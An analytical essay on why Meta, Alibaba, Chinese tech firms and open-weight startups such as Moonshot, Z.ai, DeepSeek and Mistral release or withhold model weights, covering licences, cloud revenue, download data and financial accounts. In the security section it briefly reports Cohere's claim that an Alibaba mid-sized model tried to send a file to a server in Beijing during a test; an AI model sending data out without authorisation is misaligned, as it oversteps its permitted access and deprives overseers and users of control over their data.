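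Publishing the second- or third-best open model would normally bring little attention. But Lambert finds that Western open models are used far more than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. If so, Meta could gain most of the benefit of having the best open model by having the best American one, which was a much easier target in October. Meta claimed that title in its announcement. Wang told reporters that he expected open-source AI to dominate and thought its centre of gravity should be in the United States.

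Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2 on tap* suggests that Meta was also responding to a change in demand, as the cost of running AI had surged and companies wanted more control over the models they used. This is an analyst's guess, but it fits with Meta advertising Muse Spark Open as able to run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers.

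Lobbying gives Meta another reason to release models. In the August essay Zuckerberg asked the US government to relax its rules on training data, to leave distillation alone and not to restrict foreign open models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. Meta's request for looser rules on behalf of American open models is more convincing if it publishes some, and it released Glimmer on the day of the essay. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* interprets the whole essay as describing a future that mainly benefits Meta. That may be right, but self-interest would make the releases more dependable while it lasts. This reason to publish disappears if the government grants Meta's requests or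 clearly refuses them.

The explanations for Meta's return to publishing models all concern circumstances in 2026, such as strong Chinese models, weak American competition and an open policy debate. Meta can afford to publish because it earns from advertising, but that doesn't explain why it chose October.

Meta's next small model suggests that the company hasn't settled on a release rule even for cheap models. In November it launched Muse Ember for repetitive work that a larger model has planned. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) describes Ember as the smallest Muse model. Google would probably have released the weights of a comparable Gemma model, but Meta instead sells Ember through its API, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Few hosting providers could profitably run a large open model at those prices.

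Meta waited 71 days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 before publishing its weights. On the same schedule, it would have published the weights of 1.3 on 12 November. That week Zuckerberg announced that 1.3, Wonder and Ember were available to paying customers on Google Cloud, according to Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud*. Meta would publish Wonder's weights on 22 December 2026 if it waited 71 days again, but Wang's statement suggests that it will not publish them while Wonder is still its best model.

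## Whether a cloud company publishes its best model: Alibaba and other large Chinese platforms

Unlike Meta, Alibaba has an obvious product to sell alongside a free model. It is China's biggest e-commerce company, but it also rents out computers, and customers can run its Qwen models on them. Alibaba has published hundreds of models but more often than not has kept its best one closed, so having a complementary product to sell isn't enough to make a company publish every model.

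### Qwen's release record

Alibaba calls most of its flagships "Max". The table also includes Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations whose largest models had other names.

| First offered | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, up to 397 billion parameters | open |
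| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | closed |
| Mid-2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | closed |
| 19 July 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | open by 13 August, with fewer features |
| 11 November 2026 (preview), 16 November (launch) | Qwen4-Max | closed |

News reports disagree about this record. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the newest flagship with earlier ones that Alibaba had opened, while TecAdmin treats a closed Max model as normal. TecAdmin is closer to the truth, because Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models, wrote on a download page in August 2026 that Qwen3.8 was the first generation with an open Max-class model.

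Jordamøn dates Alibaba's first closed release of a major model to September 2025. But in February 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, already called the closed Qwen2.5-Max the company's flagship, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2025). Two months later Alibaba said that all its Qwen3 models were open source (Fortune, 2025). So Alibaba has gone back and forth between open and closed releases since early 2025.

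Qwen3.8-Max is the exception among the Max models. Alibaba previewed it on 19 July and promised the weights soon, according to The Indian Express (2026). On 3 August it opened API access worldwide and said the weights would follow the next week (noze, *Qwen3.8-Max*). They were out by 13 August, when Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) discussed their licence, so Alibaba released them at most 25 days after the preview.

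The open version has fewer features than the hosted version that Alibaba sells. It reads only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer directly and has built-in tools. It handles a million tokens by default, compared with 262,144 for the open version, though users can extend the open version's limit.

Alibaba also limited who could sell the model. It released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but wrote its own licence for the flagship (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). Under that licence, a company that sells an AI work assistant or access to models needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any twelve months. Forkast reports that Alibaba planned to take a share of these companies' revenue and was still negotiating the rate.

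Alibaba had not released the weights of Qwen4-Max by early December 2026. The first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out under the Apache 2.0 licence on 4 December, 18 days after the flagship, Qwen4-Max, launched. A compressed version of the open model runs on a single graphics card, according to ITHome's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as the open model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that the Qwen team says more open models in the series are on the way, but Alibaba promised only "smaller-scale" ones in its press release.

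### From a free download to a cloud bill

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, explained the company's reasoning at a summit in Dubai in 2026. According to Alibaba Cloud's account of the talk, he said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, while "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google also own the cloud and the applications. They can therefore give the model away and earn money elsewhere, for example by selling cloud computing.

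A developer downloads a small Qwen model for free and builds a product on it. When the product attracts users and needs more computing power than the developer owns, the developer rents it. In Jordamøn's article, Wu similarly argues that models that run on people's own devices complement models that run in the cloud, because developers who use open Qwen models locally still need the cloud for production.

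The last step is weak because a developer who needs a cloud doesn't have to choose Alibaba's. Amazon also hosts Qwen models. Keeping the flagship closed solves this problem, since a developer who wants to move from a small Qwen model to the flagship can then buy it only from Alibaba.

As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose free small models attract 1,000 developers, and 100 of them later need a large model and will each spend $10,000 a year running it. If Alibaba publishes its flagship, perhaps all 100 use it but only 30 run it on Alibaba's cloud, earning Alibaba $300,000 a year. If Alibaba keeps the flagship closed, perhaps 50 switch to another company's model and 50 stay, earning Alibaba $500,000. Publishing the flagship would have to attract two thirds more developers to match that. Which choice earns more depends on whether a closed flagship keeps more customers than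 Alibaba would win if other clouds could offer the same model.

So Alibaba's argument is a good reason to publish small models, but not the largest. The case for publishing the largest is stronger if other companies' open models are so good that nearly everyone would leave a closed Qwen, or if a licence requires rival cloud companies to pay.

### What cloud growth can show

Alibaba's cloud revenue has certainly grown quickly.

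| Quarter ending | Growth over a year earlier | Strongest Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 18% | Qwen2.5-Max, closed |
| September 2025 | 34% | Qwen3, open; Qwen3-Max, closed, from September |
| December 2025 | 36% | Qwen3-Max, closed |
| March 2026 | 40%, outside customers only | Qwen3-Max, closed; Qwen3.5, open, from February |
| September 2026 | 53% | Qwen3.8-Max, open from August |

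Constellation Research's *Alibaba Cloud Q4 growth strong as Qwen, AI workloads extend reach* attributes the growth in early 2025 to AI work and says Alibaba was benefiting from its open models. Alibaba Group's own results report, *Alibaba Reports Solid Progress in AI + Cloud*, similarly puts Qwen at the centre of the AI products behind the 36%.

But the table doesn't show that free models caused the growth. Growth was slowest in early 2025, after Alibaba had been publishing models for about two years, and it kept rising after Alibaba stopped publishing its flagship that September. It also rose in the quarter when Qwen3.8-Max became open. Alibaba published small models throughout, so there is no period without them for comparison.

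Several other causes contributed. Alibaba raised some cloud storage prices by up to 34% in March 2026, which increases revenue even without new customers. It also built much more capacity. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that capital spending rose 60% in the September 2026 quarter. Alibaba said that demand was spreading beyond AI laboratories, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. Laboratories were evidently important customers, and a laboratory that rents computers to train its own model would do so whether or not Qwen was free.

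The longest series has the same problem. Alibaba's revenue from AI products at least doubled year on year in each of the 13 quarters from July–September 2023 to July–September 2026. Alibaba began publishing Qwen models in 2023, but companies everywhere also started to buy AI around then, after the success of ChatGPT.

The effect could also be real but too small to detect. AI products brought in $2.67 billion of the cloud business's $9.09 billion in revenue in the September 2026 quarter. If free models were responsible for a tenth of that AI revenue, and all of that tenth was new that year, they would have added about $267 million. Without that $267 million, the cloud business would have grown about 49% instead of 53%. No outsider could detect that difference, even though $267 million a quarter is more than $1 billion a year.

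To measure the effect, Alibaba would have to say how many paying customers first came to it through a downloaded model. Wu said that more than 290,000 companies and developers had used Qwen through Alibaba's own platform by January 2025, but this figure counts API users, some of whom may never have downloaded a model. Some writers still treat it as evidence of the effect. Jordamøn, for example, uses it as the number of developers whom the open weights attracted.

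### What people download

The first half of Alibaba's argument, that free models bring in developers, has much better support. In April 2026, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measured the use of about 1,500 open language models from the leading developers. By March 2026, users had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face 942.1 million times, nearly twice as often as Meta's Llama models. Qwen had passed Llama only in September 2025.

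Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, the models that outsiders make by adapting a published one. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. (Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that February, which may have made the month unusually good. Its share had been at least 40% since May 2025.)

Up to July 2025, the study used monthly download totals from Hugging Face, with suspicious spikes removed. After that, it used its own daily records of the totals. It identified derivatives from the label in which an uploader names the parent model, and ignored any with five downloads or fewer.

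A download here is any request for a model's files, so the count is not a number of users. Automated software tests inflate Qwen's total because they may fetch the same small model thousands of times. Other omissions reduce the total, since a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people counts once, and downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, don't count. Lambert and Brand argue that other usage data show the same trends, which is probably right for Chinese models as a group but less so for Qwen. In January 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, not Alibaba, led in the use of open models through OpenRouter.

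Alibaba's own totals are higher, partly because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and some other specialized models. Alibaba claimed a billion downloads from Hugging Face by 21 January 2026, and more than 3 billion across Hugging Face and ModelScope by August.

The sizes of the downloaded models matter more here than the total number of downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of downloads in the study. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By late May users had downloaded one 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 206.8 million times and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 only 3.8 million times, though the larger model had been out for just three months.

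Alibaba can therefore keep most of its downloads without publishing a flagship model. TecAdmin estimates that a model the size of Qwen4-Max would need well over a terabyte of memory even when compressed, so hardly any of the people who download small Qwen models could run it.

Large models have more influence than their downloads suggest, because hosts download them once and then serve many customers. DeepSeek's models had about 128 million downloads by January 2026, far fewer than Qwen's, but they processed 31.1% of the tokens in OpenRouter's figures for open models that month. This kind of popularity is less valuable to a company that sells cloud computing, though, because much of the money goes to whichever host runs the model.

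### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Money is the simplest explanation, but Alibaba's revenue target is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because Alibaba did not need to close a model to stay on course. Reaching $100 billion a year within five years requires growth of more than 40% a year, according to Jordamøn. Revenue in the September 2026 quarter was equivalent to about $36 billion a year. At 40% growth, Alibaba would reach its target in about three years, and it is growing faster than that.

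Cash is a more pressing problem. Alibaba spent $5.14 billion more than it took in that quarter, mostly because of its data centres, and its shares had fallen about 40% since January. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, said the company was aiming for positive free cash flow as its AI income grew. A flagship model that only Alibaba can sell helps bring paying customers to those data centres.

Investors don't always punish openness, however. Forkast reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong around the release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights. Investors may have been responding to the model's quality or to the licence terms, which could bring in payments from other hosts.

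Alibaba charges 25% less for the closed Qwen4-Max than it did for the open Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 and $6, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from DeepLearning.AI. The number of parameters the model uses for each token also fell by 25%. If Alibaba closed the model for commercial reasons, it seems to have cared more about making all of the sales itself than about earning a higher margin on each.

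Alibaba made the Qwen4 architecture public. In August it published a mid-sized model that already used the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, and December's small model uses it too. Rivals can study both models but not the flagship's weights. Alibaba would have kept the flagship's training data and methods private even if it had released those weights.

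Security is the main alternative explanation. Alibaba removed training data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking computer systems, but kept data about finding and fixing flaws. A month earlier, the Canadian AI company Cohere had said that the mid-sized model from August tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Such an incident could make any company nervous about publishing a stronger model.

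But a company that has removed a model's most dangerous skills has less reason to withhold the weights. Bloomberg journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 and then published it. The security explanation also doesn't fit Alibaba's other products. The company published versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video generator, WAN, but kept versions 2.5 to 2.7 closed, along with its newer image models. These models can't be used to hack into a bank, so Alibaba almost certainly kept them closed for commercial reasons.

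In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export rules that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max from data centres in Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt and Tokyo, so it didn't wait for the final rules before offering the model abroad. If those rules require it, Alibaba can switch off an API in Virginia, but it can't recall weights from foreign computers. The draft therefore gave Alibaba a reason to prefer selling API access over publishing the weights.

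The draft can explain only part of Alibaba's behavior, because the company had released Qwen2.5-Max without publishing its weights 21 months before the proposal, and then did the same with Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba's decision to publish Qwen3.8-Max is more puzzling, since it normally keeps its Max models closed.

Alibaba promised to publish the weights just three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and around the time of Xi Jinping's commitment to open source. With a strong free rival about to appear, a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have lost many customers anyway. Qwen3.8-Max was only the second-best open model on Artificial Analysis's index, so Alibaba, much like Meta in October, published a model that other open models had already made less valuable.

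By November the political pressure to publish was weaker, and the draft rules discouraged it. Competition had not eased. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scores 75.7 on one coding test, against 75.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 48.5 on another, against 67.2. If a strong rival were enough to make Alibaba publish, it should have published again. The commercial motive explains most of Alibaba's release decisions, and security and the draft rules may explain why it didn't make a second exception.

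### Large companies with other income

Tencent earns most of its money from games and from WeChat, a messaging and payments app. Lambert and Brand list Tencent among the Chinese publishers of open models. According to Ding and Anderson, in November 2026 the company reduced the hacking abilities of its new Hy4 model before releasing it. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Income from games makes it easier for Tencent to give up revenue from a model, but does not reduce that risk.

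Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and cars. In December 2025 it published MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. By January, the model's share of tokens in OpenRouter's figures for the most used open models had risen from nothing to 27.2%, though Lambert and Brand note that its Hugging Face downloads barely reflected this success. Xiaomi had few model customers to lose and could gain a lot of attention. It can also use a better model in its devices whether or not others use it. Its decision looks more like a newcomer's than a hardware seller's, so whether it publishes its later flagships will be a better test of how hardware sellers behave.

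Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, kept its Ernie models closed for years and began to publish them in 2025. It earned money from advertising and cloud computing before and after, so that income can't explain the change. DeepSeek had released R1 that January, and a closed model is hard to sell if it is weaker than a free one. Baidu fits the argument that companies publish when they are behind, though it had once been ahead in China.

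ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has an advertising business much like Meta's, but in 2025 it kept its main Doubao models closed and published only smaller ones. Its Doubao app was already among the most popular chatbots in China, so the company could reach users without publishing its best model's weights. Developers who wanted that model had to use ByteDance's cloud.

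## Whether startups can give weights away and still earn

The startups Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral and Reflection released many of the strongest open models of 2026, but they have no social network or online shop to pay for the models' development. The two that publish accounts lose a lot of money. How long these startups can keep releasing open models depends on what they can sell when anyone can download their main product, and on how long investors will cover the rest of their costs.

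### Where the money comes from

The main income comes from selling access to the same models that the company gives away. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, so most people who use the model pay someone else to run it, and its developer is an obvious choice. Moonshot's *annual recurring revenue*, which usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after the company released Kimi K2.5, as CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reported. By October it was $1 billion, and people familiar with the company expected $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. (The measure projects the latest month forward, so a fast-growing company can report $1 billion long before it has earned that much.)

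Startups also sell subscriptions to their own apps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin told employees that paying subscribers had increased by 170% since the launch of an earlier Kimi model.

Other customers pay for *private deployment*, in which the developer's engineers install a model on the customer's own machines and adapt it. This suits banks and public bodies that won't send their data elsewhere. A developer can sell this service even if it gives the weights away, because the customer is mostly paying for the engineers' time. But each new customer needs more of that time, so the business is hard to expand.

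A startup can also charge hosting providers that resell its model, as Moonshot has done since K3.

The last source is investors, whose money isn't income but pays for training. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Its recurring revenue was then between $200 million and $300 million a year, so the round brought in as much as seven to ten years of revenue at that rate.

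Open weights probably helped attract these investors. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* says almost nobody in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its earlier models were good and cheap. K3 then put the company on the front page of The New York Times.

### A host that never paid for training

A host can download Reflection's Beam without paying for its training. One stage of that training, reinforcement learning, used about 10,500 Nvidia processors for four weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). That is about 7 million processor-hours, so this stage alone would cost about $28 million at an assumed $4 per processor-hour.

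Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model that costs $1 per million tokens to run. Customers want 100 trillion tokens a year and pay $3 per million. If the model is closed and the developer has enough processors to meet that demand, it earns $200 million a year after running costs, twice what it spent on training.

If the developer publishes the weights, a host with the same running costs can charge $1.50 a batch and make 50 cents on each. The developer has to match that price. If hosts take three quarters of the sales, the developer makes 50 cents on each of 25 million batches, or $12.5 million a year. At that rate, it would need eight years to recover the cost of the model, which may be out of date within a year.

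If the licence requires hosts to hand over 30% of what they charge, a host that still wants its 50 cents has to raise its price to $2.14, of which 64 cents goes to the developer. The developer then makes $1.14 on each batch it sells itself and 64 cents on each batch the hosts sell, for a total of about $77 million.

| Developer's yearly earnings before training costs | It has processors for all 100 million batches | It has processors for 25 million |
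|---|---|---|
| Closed model at $3 | $200 million | $50 million |
| Published, hosts pay nothing, price falls to $1.50 | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Published, hosts pay 30%, price falls to $2.14 | $77 million | $77 million |

A developer that is short of processors therefore earns more by publishing its model and charging hosts than by keeping it closed at its current price. It would have to raise that price above $4 to earn as much from a closed model.

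Moonshot and Z.ai both seem to be in this position. CnTechPost reports that after K2.5 came out, some of Moonshot's business customers offered to commit to spending tens of millions of dollars in return for priority on its processors. Z.ai has admitted that shortages at busy times affect the quality of its service, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*.

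Once these companies have enough chips, they will be more tempted to close their models, because in the example a closed model then earns more than twice as much as an open one. Better access to chips could therefore make the models stronger but lead to fewer open releases.

### How Moonshot charges hosts

Moonshot's first licence of this kind, published for Kimi K2 in July 2025, required no payment, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. K3's licence instead requires large hosting providers to reach an agreement with Moonshot. Its yearly threshold of $20 million includes the revenue of a host's affiliates (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so a big cloud company can't avoid the rule by setting up a small subsidiary.

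Companies that only use K3 internally don't need an agreement. According to Sacra, companies that build it into a particular feature of their own product don't need one either. A retailer with a K3 shopping assistant pays Moonshot nothing unless it also buys tokens from Moonshot's API, so the licence mainly affects companies that compete with Moonshot to sell access to K3.

In August 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earned from K3, the same terms it had outlined to other large customers, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and might have ended without a deal. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* reports that it was still unresolved how to divide the money, who could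 see which data, and how to check the number of tokens.

Moonshot needs a way to check reported sales because it can't see what happens on Amazon's servers. If a host reported only 80% of its sales, a 30% share would amount to 24% of actual sales. An audit would solve that, but customers who chose an American cloud to keep their data away from a Chinese company may not want Moonshot's auditors there.

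The evidence on whether hosts comply is limited but fairly encouraging for Moonshot. Sacra says smaller platforms have signed revenue-sharing agreements, and Interconnected also says American companies are making such deals. The three big cloud companies chose to negotiate, although they could have downloaded K3 like anyone else. On the day Moonshot released the weights, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In the example, hosts that pay nothing charge half the closed price. If hosts were paying Moonshot, one would expect equal prices, but a shortage of processors would also keep prices up.

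Hosts have a stronger reason to obey the licence than the companies that ignore rules about displaying a model's name. A host has to advertise which models it sells, so Moonshot can find an unlicensed host in minutes, while outsiders may not know which model a retailer's shopping assistant uses. Large cloud companies also have a lot to lose in court, even if the licence turns out to be weak. The risk is much smaller for a small host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue.

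Contracts bring a new risk. Interconnected argues that the US government could forbid a deal with Moonshot more easily than a free download.

Moonshot has continued to publish weights since it began charging hosts. It released the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, after first offering the model through its apps and API, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its recurring revenue had grown tenfold since March. Under the argument that companies close as they catch up, this growth would make publishing less attractive. But charging hosts reduces $s$, the share of income lost by publishing, in the formula $A > sV$, and $s$ may even be negative for a company short of processors. Moonshot can therefore keep publishing for longer than a company with an ordinary permissive licence.

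### The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax

Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their accounts for the first half of the year are the best evidence of what these businesses earn.

| January to June 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth over a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Share from API and similar services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
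| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) | $296.9 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan (about $292 million) | $293.0 million |

MiniMax's figures come from MiniMax (2026), and Z.ai's come from Ekonomim and Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for these companies is mostly computing. The adjusted losses leave out items such as shares given to staff as pay.

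In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 84.8% of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. By the first half of 2026, that business had shrunk by a fifth, while API revenue had grown 28-fold. Companies that host Z.ai's published weights can compete for its API customers but can't easily take over private installations, so Z.ai now has more to lose by publishing its weights.

Z.ai still has little to lose by releasing its weights. It kept only 24.6% of its API revenue after the cost of serving customers, or about 200 million yuan ($30 million) in six months. It spent more than ten times that on research. Even if closing its models had doubled its API business, the extra profit would have covered less than a tenth of the research budget.

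That may change soon. Z.ai's August sales were equivalent to $1.6 billion a year. At that rate and the same margin, six months of sales would bring in about 1.3 billion yuan before research costs, around 60% of what the company spent on research in the first half. Sales would have to grow by roughly another 60% to cover the rest, if research spending stayed flat. Analysts expect Z.ai to post an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a J.P. Morgan note cited in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

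Price competition is one reason to doubt that startups can give weights away and still earn. Z.ai's first-half sales were about 30% below analysts' average forecast, and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) reports doubts about whether Chinese startups can profit while cutting prices to win customers. Keeping a model closed prevents customers from getting it through another host, but it offers limited protection from a price war because they can still switch to a rival's model.

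MiniMax depends less on its API. Its own products, including the video generator Hailuo AI, brought in $42.6 million. People who pay for a video app probably don't compare hosts for the model behind it. MiniMax has also published the weights of a newer video model, H3. According to 卜 (2026) in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*, 60.8% of its revenue came from customers outside mainland China.

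Relative to their sales, closed laboratories have lost money on a similar scale to open-weight startups. Wing's *Kimi*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its reported net loss at $38.5 billion, or $2.94 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax lost $3.07 for every dollar of revenue, and Z.ai lost 2.17 yuan for every yuan. The comparison is rough because net losses include non-cash accounting changes, but it suggests that the cost of research affects losses more than whether a company publishes its weights.

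The two companies have plenty of money for now. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June and raised another HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) in July, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. Together, these would cover more than five years of losses at the first-half rate. But the adjusted loss had more than doubled in a year, and if it kept doubling every year, the money would last about two years.

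Z.ai published GLM-5.3 as an open model after listing on the stock market, so investors have not so far pushed it towards closed models, as they were expected to do with startups. In June the release of GLM-5.2, also open, helped to lift the company's market value above HK$1 trillion, though investors may have liked the model because it was strong, whether or not it was open. By 31 August the value had fallen by about 60%, to HK$556 billion (about $71 billion). Even 1% of that is more than twenty times the profit Z.ai made from its API in the first half, before research costs. As long as the company depends on selling shares, investors' opinion of open weights matters more to it than the customers it loses to other companies that host its models.

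### DeepSeek and outside money

DeepSeek began without any of these pressures. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business site 36Kr, he said that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise funds and that access to advanced chips was a bigger problem than money. He argued that a closed model gives only a temporary lead because others catch up, and that a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that publishing earned it respect and helped attract talented people. He said the company would not switch to closed models.

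DeepSeek has followed that policy from R1 in January 2025 through the V4 models of 2026. Wing calls DeepSeek the largest model family on OpenRouter, with 16.3% of the traffic.

Liang's argument is easiest to act on when a company's owner doesn't need the company to make money. High-Flyer was paying for DeepSeek's research, so DeepSeek could treat lost API sales as unimportant. It could also use its openness to attract staff without having to show that they would bring in as much money as they cost.

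In autumn 2026 DeepSeek was finishing a funding round that could value it at more than $74 billion, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Chinesa Moonshot conclui ronda de financiamento antes de entrar na bolsa*. DeepSeek also hoped to start the process of listing its shares in Shanghai before the end of the year.

A change in DeepSeek's ownership should be a useful test of the view that investors end open releases, because the founder and his stated beliefs would stay the same. If DeepSeek then kept a flagship model closed or began to charge companies that host its models, investor pressure would be a likely explanation, though its growing API business would be another.

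### Mistral and Reflection

Mistral has changed its release policy several times. It became known in 2023 for small models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, then launched Mistral Large in February 2024 as a closed model. That July it published the weights of Large 2 for research use only, one day after Meta released Llama 3.1. It kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, but released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December.

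Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported that Mistral published them on 29 October, 23 days after the preview. The licence lets companies adapt the model and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. So Mistral, like Moonshot, began in 2026 to charge hosts for a flagship model that they could otherwise have sold access to without paying Mistral.

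Mistral says it used the delay to give the previewed model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28% to 41% before release. The company also reserves a specialized version for selected partners, such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

Mistral's main selling point is independence. It trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres and advertises it for *sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a country or organization can control itself. Customers who want this are partly paying for open weights, which keep working if the supplier fails or changes its terms. Chinese open models still score higher overall, as news.at notes, but a European ministry may not want to use them. Investors seem to like the plan, having put €3 billion into Mistral in September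 at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

Reflection makes a similar case to American companies. Its chief executive argues that nobody can own intelligence unless it is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection previewed Beam on 5 October and released the weights eleven days later. It had said it would use Apache 2.0, which lets hosts resell the model without paying Reflection.

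The company promotes Beam as cheap to run. It estimates the computation behind an answer as

$$C = 2NT,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters, 23 billion for Beam, and $T$ is the average number of tokens the model generates. By this measure, Reflection says, Beam does about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computation. Help Net Security points out that the formula leaves out the work of reading the prompt and other costs of running a service.

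Customers would welcome such savings, but the savings don't protect Reflection from other companies that host Beam. Anyone who runs the model gets the same efficiency, and a company that charges by the token earns less when a task needs fewer tokens. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, describes Reflection's bet that businesses will care more about the cost of a finished task than about the best test scores. Even if that is right, Reflection needs something to sell that other hosts can't offer.

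For now, investors and large partnerships support Reflection. Nvidia is one of its backers, and Reflection has discussed raising $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). It is also part of a US-brokered project to build sovereign AI in South Korea. A permissive licence makes sense at this stage because Reflection has few API customers to lose and because companies that host Beam can help make it known.

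### When startups opened and when they closed

Startups' changes in release policy suggest a pattern, but there have been too few to be sure of it. Baichuan, for example, released the weights of its first language models in 2023 but kept its next flagship models closed in 2024. It later focused on medicine and began releasing weights again.

| Company | Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
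| Baichuan | early 2024 | closed its flagship | its closed models were better than its free ones |
| Mistral | February 2024 | closed its flagship | no free model was as good |
| Mistral | July 2024 | published its flagship for research only | Llama 3.1 had appeared the day before |
| Moonshot | July 2025 | published its flagship | its closed model had done badly, and DeepSeek's R1 was free |
| Mistral | December 2025 | published its flagship under Apache 2.0 | Chinese open models were strong |
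| Moonshot | July 2026 | began to charge hosts | its sales were growing fast and it was short of processors |
| Mistral | October 2026 | began to charge hosts for its flagship | it had a large new investment and its own data centres |

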